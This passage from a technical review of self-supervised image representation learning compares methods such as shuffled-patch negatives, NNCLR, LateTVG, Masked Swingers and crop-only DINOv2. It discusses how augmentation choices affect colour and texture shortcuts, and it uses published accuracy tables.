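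They then trained models on ImageNet-100 with the new negatives and tested them on ordinary photographs, sketches, pictures altered by style transfer, and other renditions such as artworks.

| Training | Photographs (%) | Sketches (%) | Repainted (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 77.9 | 28.2 | 16.2 | 32.9 |
| With generated textures, α = 2 | 77.8 | 29.1 | 16.6 | 33.4 |
| With shuffled patches, α = 2 | 79.4 | 31.8 | 17.4 | 34.8 |
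| With shuffled patches, α = 3 | 75.6 | 34.0 | 18.6 | 36.9 |
| BYOL | 78.8 | 35.8 | 15.0 | 39.5 |
| BYOL with shuffled patches | 78.8 | 36.8 | 15.5 | 41.2 |

Shuffled patches helped more than generated textures, perhaps because each photograph gets new shuffled patches every time it is used but has only one generated texture. With the moderate penalty, shuffled patches improved accuracy on every test. The stronger penalty raised accuracy by another 2.3 points on sketches but lowered it by 3.8 on photographs. Ge and colleagues found that texture helps to identify dog breeds and classes such as dishrags, so penalizing texture use too strongly removes useful information.

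Shuffled patches could introduce a new shortcut, because a network could learn to detect the straight lines where the patches join and ignore the texture. Ge and colleagues varied the patch size to make this harder, and their measurements suggest that the network didn't learn this shortcut. Training on shuffled patches also lowered the similarity between photographs and generated textures, which contain no such joins. The similarity fell from 0.41 to 0.35 at the moderate setting and to 0.19 at the stronger one.

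They also compared shuffled patches with implicit feature modification, using Robinson and colleagues' training settings. Accuracy on photographs was 80.0 per cent for plain MoCo v2, up to 81.2 per cent with implicit feature modification and 81.5 per cent with shuffled patches. On sketches, the best figures were 31.9 per cent for implicit feature modification and 34.2 per cent for shuffled patches. Shuffled patches, which target texture specifically, did better on sketches, where texture is least useful, but their designers had to decide in advance that texture was the problem.

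### Do nearest neighbours correct a colour bias or reinforce it?

Another option is to take the positive from a different photograph. In NNCLR, the method that Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2021), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, describe, the program stores the vectors of recent images in a queue. It finds the stored vector nearest to the first view, $\text{NN}(z)$, and uses it in place of that view:

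$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{NN}(z)\cdot z^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\text{NN}(z)\cdot z_k^{+}/\tau)}$$

Here $z^{+}$ is the second view of the same photograph, and the sum covers the second views of all photographs in the batch. If the first view shows a brown dog, the stored vector might come from another brown dog in a different pose. Cropping and recolouring a single photograph can't produce that kind of variation.

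Replacing the first view with its neighbour raised linear accuracy on ImageNet from 71.4 to 74.5 per cent. It also made the method much less dependent on colour changes. After 300 epochs, NNCLR scored 72.9 per cent with the full set of augmentations and 68.2 per cent with random crops alone, a drop of 4.7 points. The equivalent drops were 27.6 points for SimCLR and 13.1 for BYOL. After 1,000 epochs, NNCLR scored 74.9 per cent with the full set and 73.3 per cent with crops alone, a drop of only 1.6 points.

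This is surprising, because the network chooses its own neighbours. If it groups images by colour, a red car's nearest neighbour may be a red bird, and training will pull the two closer together. In the example with red and blue cars and birds, an encoder with two outputs used one for colour and none for class, so it gave red cars and red birds the same vector. That encoder's neighbours always share the anchor's colour but share its class only half the time. Using them as positives would raise the eigenvalue for colour from 0.8 to 1 and lower the one for class from 0.4 to 0. If recolouring had already put class ahead of colour, the same procedure would strengthen class instead.

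In this example, neighbours amplify whichever feature already dominates distance. An encoder that represents both features is safer, because the closest match to a red car is another red car, provided the queue contains one. Closer neighbours are more likely to match in several features at once, which fits two of Dwibedi and colleagues' results. Enlarging the queue from 8,192 to 98,304 vectors raised accuracy from 73.6 to 75.4 per cent, and choosing at random among the 32 nearest vectors instead of always taking the nearest lowered it from 74.9 to 73.2 per cent.

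Neighbours can also make colour a less useful shortcut. Two crops of one photograph share its exact tint, lighting and camera, while a neighbour from another photograph usually matches these only roughly. The network can still use broad colour categories, but can no longer rely on the finer details that identify a photograph. This may be why NNCLR performs so well with crops alone.

By the end of training, the chosen neighbour shared the anchor's ImageNet class about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent expected by chance. Dwibedi and colleagues suggest that many mismatches come from crops that show only background. Some neighbours shared an incidental feature instead. In one example, the neighbours chosen for a picture of a dog were other pictures with cages in them, and none showed a dog. When the researchers used labels to force every neighbour to have the right class, accuracy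 after 300 epochs rose from 72.9 to 75.8 per cent, so wrong neighbours had lowered accuracy by about three points.

Training on neighbours seems to correct a bias more than it reinforces it on ImageNet, but the evidence is indirect. A better test would be to train with crops alone and count how often the neighbours share a class and how often they share only colours. The answer could differ for tissue slides, because if a model already groups patches by hospital, many of the neighbours will come from the same hospital, and training on them could strengthen that grouping.

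### Pruning the network for one view

*Views Can Be Deceiving*, by Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, presents LateTVG, a method that modifies the network during training. It makes two views of each image in the usual way, then passes one through the encoder and the other through a temporary copy of the encoder with the smallest weights in the later layers set to zero. Training then pulls the two outputs together. The researchers describe this as augmentation in *feature space* because it changes a view's representation without changing its pixels.

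They tested it on five datasets in which an irrelevant attribute correlates with the class. CelebA contains faces, CMNIST contains coloured digits and MetaShift contains animals in different surroundings. Spurious CIFAR-10 contains small photographs with a misleading cue added, and Waterbirds contains birds on backgrounds that usually match their type. In each dataset, some groups don't follow the correlation, such as waterbirds on land.

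Before testing the method, the researchers estimated the edges of the augmentation graph, which represent how strongly augmentation connects each pair of groups. They trained classifiers to tell the groups in each pair apart after augmentation, and took a higher error rate as a sign of a stronger connection. On Waterbirds, the error rate was 25.3 per cent for groups that shared a background but not a class, and 11.2 per cent for groups that shared a class but not a background. On CMNIST, the figures were 31.6 and 8.3 per cent. The augmentation-graph theory predicts that models will group images by the irrelevant attribute under these conditions, although the error rates also depend on how hard the groups were to separate before augmentation.

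The next table shows *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and attribute. Hamidieh and colleagues trained the linear classifiers on balanced data, so the attribute didn't predict the class at that stage.

| Dataset | SimCLR (%) | SimCLR with LateTVG (%) | SimSiam (%) | SimSiam with LateTVG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 45.5 | 59.3 | 42.3 | 79.6 |
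| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 36.5 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 61.4 |
| Waterbirds | 43.8 | 55.4 | 48.3 | 56.3 |
| CelebA | 76.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 83.1 |
| CMNIST | 81.7 | 83.8 | 80.7 | 83.1 |

LateTVG improved every result, but its 37.3-point gain on MetaShift with SimSiam was much larger than any other. Even with LateTVG, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two classes. The figures are for each method's best settings, and finding those settings for a new dataset may require labelled examples from the minority groups.

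The researchers suggest that pruning makes the network "forget" unusual examples first. The pruned copy then represents a waterbird on land poorly, which raises the loss for that picture and makes training concentrate on it. They took this idea from research on supervised networks and didn't test it separately. In the finished representations for Waterbirds, the error rate for groups with the same background barely moved, from 44.9 to 44.6 per cent, while the rate for groups with the same class rose from 9.4 to 13.5 per cent, so background still connected the groups much more strongly than class did.

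Rebalancing the unlabelled data didn't reliably help. Hamidieh and colleagues repeated images from the smaller groups until every group was equally common, then trained SimSiam. Worst-group accuracy rose by 4.1 points on CelebA but fell by 19.4 on Spurious CIFAR-10. The graph in the example with cars and birds shows why balance isn't enough. All four combinations were equally common, but colour still came first because the augmentations linked images by colour more often than by class.

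### What does predicting hidden pixels reward?

Masked pixel prediction doesn't require a network to pick out a matching view, so the network can't solve the task just by finding a feature that identifies the photograph. The loss covers every hidden patch. Knowing that a picture is mostly green helps the network predict hidden grass, but still leaves large errors on hidden patches that show a dog's legs.

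In this task, the model can still lower its error directly by getting many low-level details right, even when they have nothing to do with the class. A hidden patch of lawn usually has the same colour and texture as the visible lawn around it, and edges often continue from one patch into the next.

The usual way of preparing the targets removes part of the colour information. Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Masked Swingers* that a masked autoencoder subtracts each patch's average value from its pixels and divides by their standard deviation. For example, a plain patch with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has targets of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. A patch half as bright, with values of 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05, has the same targets. The network therefore has to predict that the patch is red, but not how bright it is.

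I-JEPA and related methods predict representations instead of pixels. A student network receives the visible part of the picture and learns to predict the vectors that a teacher network, a moving average of the student, produces for the rest. Researchers hope the teacher's vectors will leave out unpredictable detail, such as the position of each blade of grass, so the student won't have to represent it. According to *You Don't Need Data-Augmentation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), I-JEPA performs strongly when masking is the only change made to the images.

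Predicting representations allows a model to discard low-level features but doesn't require it to. Colour is easy to predict from the visible part of a picture, so if the teacher represents the green of a lawn, the student can lower its loss by representing it too. Averaging the student's weights into the teacher then keeps the colour in the teacher's representation.

Fuller and colleagues used frozen representations to predict the positions of objects in three simple video games. Bootleg, which predicts representations, had a larger error than the official masked autoencoder on one game (0.085 against 0.035) and smaller errors on the other two (0.008 against 0.034 and 0.061 against 0.123). It therefore didn't consistently lose low-level information about position. However, the models differed in training as well as in their targets, and the tests didn't measure colour.

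### Exchanging image summaries

Fuller and colleagues' own method, Masked Swingers, adds view matching to masked pixel prediction. The program makes two views of a photograph, hides patches of each, and encodes them separately. For each view, the encoder outputs one vector that summarises it and others that describe its visible patches. The program then swaps the two summaries, and a decoder reconstructs each view from its own visible patches and the other view's summary. A summary lowers the loss only if it contains something useful for both views.

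After 800 epochs, Half-Swingers, the version that swaps summaries half the time, scored 4.2 points higher than a comparable masked autoencoder on nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet, but 1.1 points lower on linear accuracy (63.9 per cent against 65.0). Swapping therefore seems to have changed which images were close together more than it added information about class.

This result depended heavily on augmenting the views separately. When Fuller and colleagues gave both views the same augmentation, so that only the hidden patches differed, nearest-neighbour accuracy after 200 epochs fell from 50.3 to 12.1 per cent. Ordinary masked autoencoding scored 38.0 per cent. With identical augmentation, a summary can help the decoder by recording the view's tint and framing, so training does less to make the network record what the picture shows. The experiment can't separate the effect of tint from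 that of framing, because the views shared both.

Masked Swingers also includes a second test of nearest neighbours. The researchers took a Half-Swingers model that had trained for 800 epochs and trained it for another 50, swapping summaries between each photograph and its nearest neighbour in the ImageNet training set. During these 50 epochs, they used only crops and flips as augmentations and updated the neighbours after every epoch.

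| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 56.1 | 61.3 |
| Plant and animal species | 15.1 | 21.2 |
| Fungus species | 23.6 | 27.8 |
| Finding the same object or place | 25.6 | 27.0 |
| Re-identifying individual animals | 18.8 | 18.4 |
| Recognising handwritten characters | 77.3 | 70.0 |

The object and animal re-identification figures are mean average precision, which measures how highly a search ranks the right pictures. The others are percentages of correct answers. ImageNet accuracy rose by 5.3 points with only about 6 per cent more computation. But the figures compare one model before and after further training, so some of the change may come from the extra epochs or the lighter augmentation.

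The losses are consistent with training that favours what neighbouring images have in common. A zebra's nearest neighbour is likely to be a different zebra, so the exact stripe pattern that identifies an individual no longer helps with reconstruction. This loss was small, at 0.45 points. The loss on handwritten characters was 7.25 points, perhaps because small differences between strokes matter there, and a summary shared by similar photographs doesn't need to record them. Fuller and colleagues didn't measure the neighbours' colours, so colour may have become either more or less important.

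Starting to use neighbours late probably helped. The model already classified more than half of ImageNet correctly by nearest neighbours, so many of the neighbours used would have been from the right class. NNCLR uses neighbours from the beginning of training, when they are much less reliable.

### Pairs that occur naturally

Video frames and captioned images provide positive pairs without artificial alteration. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance*, Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues (2026) argue that such pairs can reflect real changes better than augmentation does. For example, brightening every pixel doesn't reproduce how light falls differently on each object when someone moves from a room into the street.

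Natural pairs cause a different problem, because one picture can have many plausible partners. A car at a junction may turn left or right in the next frame. If the network can't predict which, it can lower its loss by leaving the car's direction out of its representation. A method called AdaSSL gives the network an extra variable that describes what changed between the two pictures. It also penalises the amount of information in that variable, which could otherwise contain the second picture's whole representation and make the prediction trivial. In the researchers' experiments, AdaSSL recovered fine detail in images better than the baselines did, and it captured changes in the speed of objects in videos that the baselines discarded.

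Taking the two views from video doesn't solve the colour problem. Consecutive frames usually have almost the same colours, lighting and background, so they share even more low-level information than two separately recoloured crops. In Tian and colleagues' moving-digit experiment, the network learned almost nothing about the digit when the views shared a background. Captions are better because they contain no pixels, but a network trained on them may learn little about whatever they don't mention.

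### Cropping and little else

Moutakanni and colleagues make the strongest case against carefully designed augmentation, in a paper first titled *You Don't Need Data-Augmentation in Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained DINOv2 with crops and masking but without colour changes or blur. In a separate experiment, they applied the same colour changes to every view.

| Training images | Alterations besides masking | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
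|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | Crops and resizing, adjusted settings | 78.7 |
| ImageNet-22k | Crops | 84.0 |
| 142 million images | Crops | 83.4 |
| 142 million images | Full set | 84.4 |

When Moutakanni and colleagues trained on 142 million images, removing every augmentation except crops and masking lowered the score by only one point. The model trained on the smaller ImageNet-22k dataset did slightly better than the model trained on the larger one, perhaps because the ImageNet-22k photographs are more like those in the test. So once a dataset is big enough, more images don't guarantee a better result.

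These results contradict the claim that a network trained without colour changes will inevitably match crops by colour and learn little else, but they don't show that the shortcut was absent. Two crops of a photograph share the same colours whether the collection contains 1 million or 142 million photographs, and a larger collection doesn't by itself make it harder to find a match within a batch.

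More data could still make other features more useful to learn. In Kasetty and colleagues' account of supervised learning, a complex rule becomes the better choice once there are enough examples to justify its extra length. Colour doesn't always show which crops belong together, so a network may do better if it also learns shape, and a large, varied dataset gives it more opportunity to do so. But Kasetty and colleagues didn't test this reasoning on DINOv2, and the same results also fit Moutakanni and colleagues' explanation that augmentations mainly supply variety.

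The training objective matters at least as much as the amount of data. Without separate colour changes and similar alterations, Seitzer and colleagues' JEM scored 74.8 per cent after training on ImageNet-22k, while DINOv2 reached 84.0 per cent on the same collection with crops alone. The two studies used different kinds of classifier on the frozen representations, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. JEM may depend more on colour changes because its crops share a patch grid. NNCLR reached 73.3 per cent with crops alone on the smaller standard ImageNet. Its positives came from other photographs, which may have supplied some of the variety that DINOv2 got from a larger collection.

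Linear accuracy also doesn't fully show how a model groups images. A model trained with crops alone could score 83.4 per cent and still place a red car closer to a red bird than to a blue car. Comparing the colours and classes of nearest neighbours in the models trained with and without colour changes would show whether their groupings differ more than the one-point difference in accuracy suggests.

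For small, specialised collections, scale isn't yet a practical substitute for augmentation design. In Moummad and colleagues' experiment on plant species, crops and flips alone gave by far the lowest accuracy.
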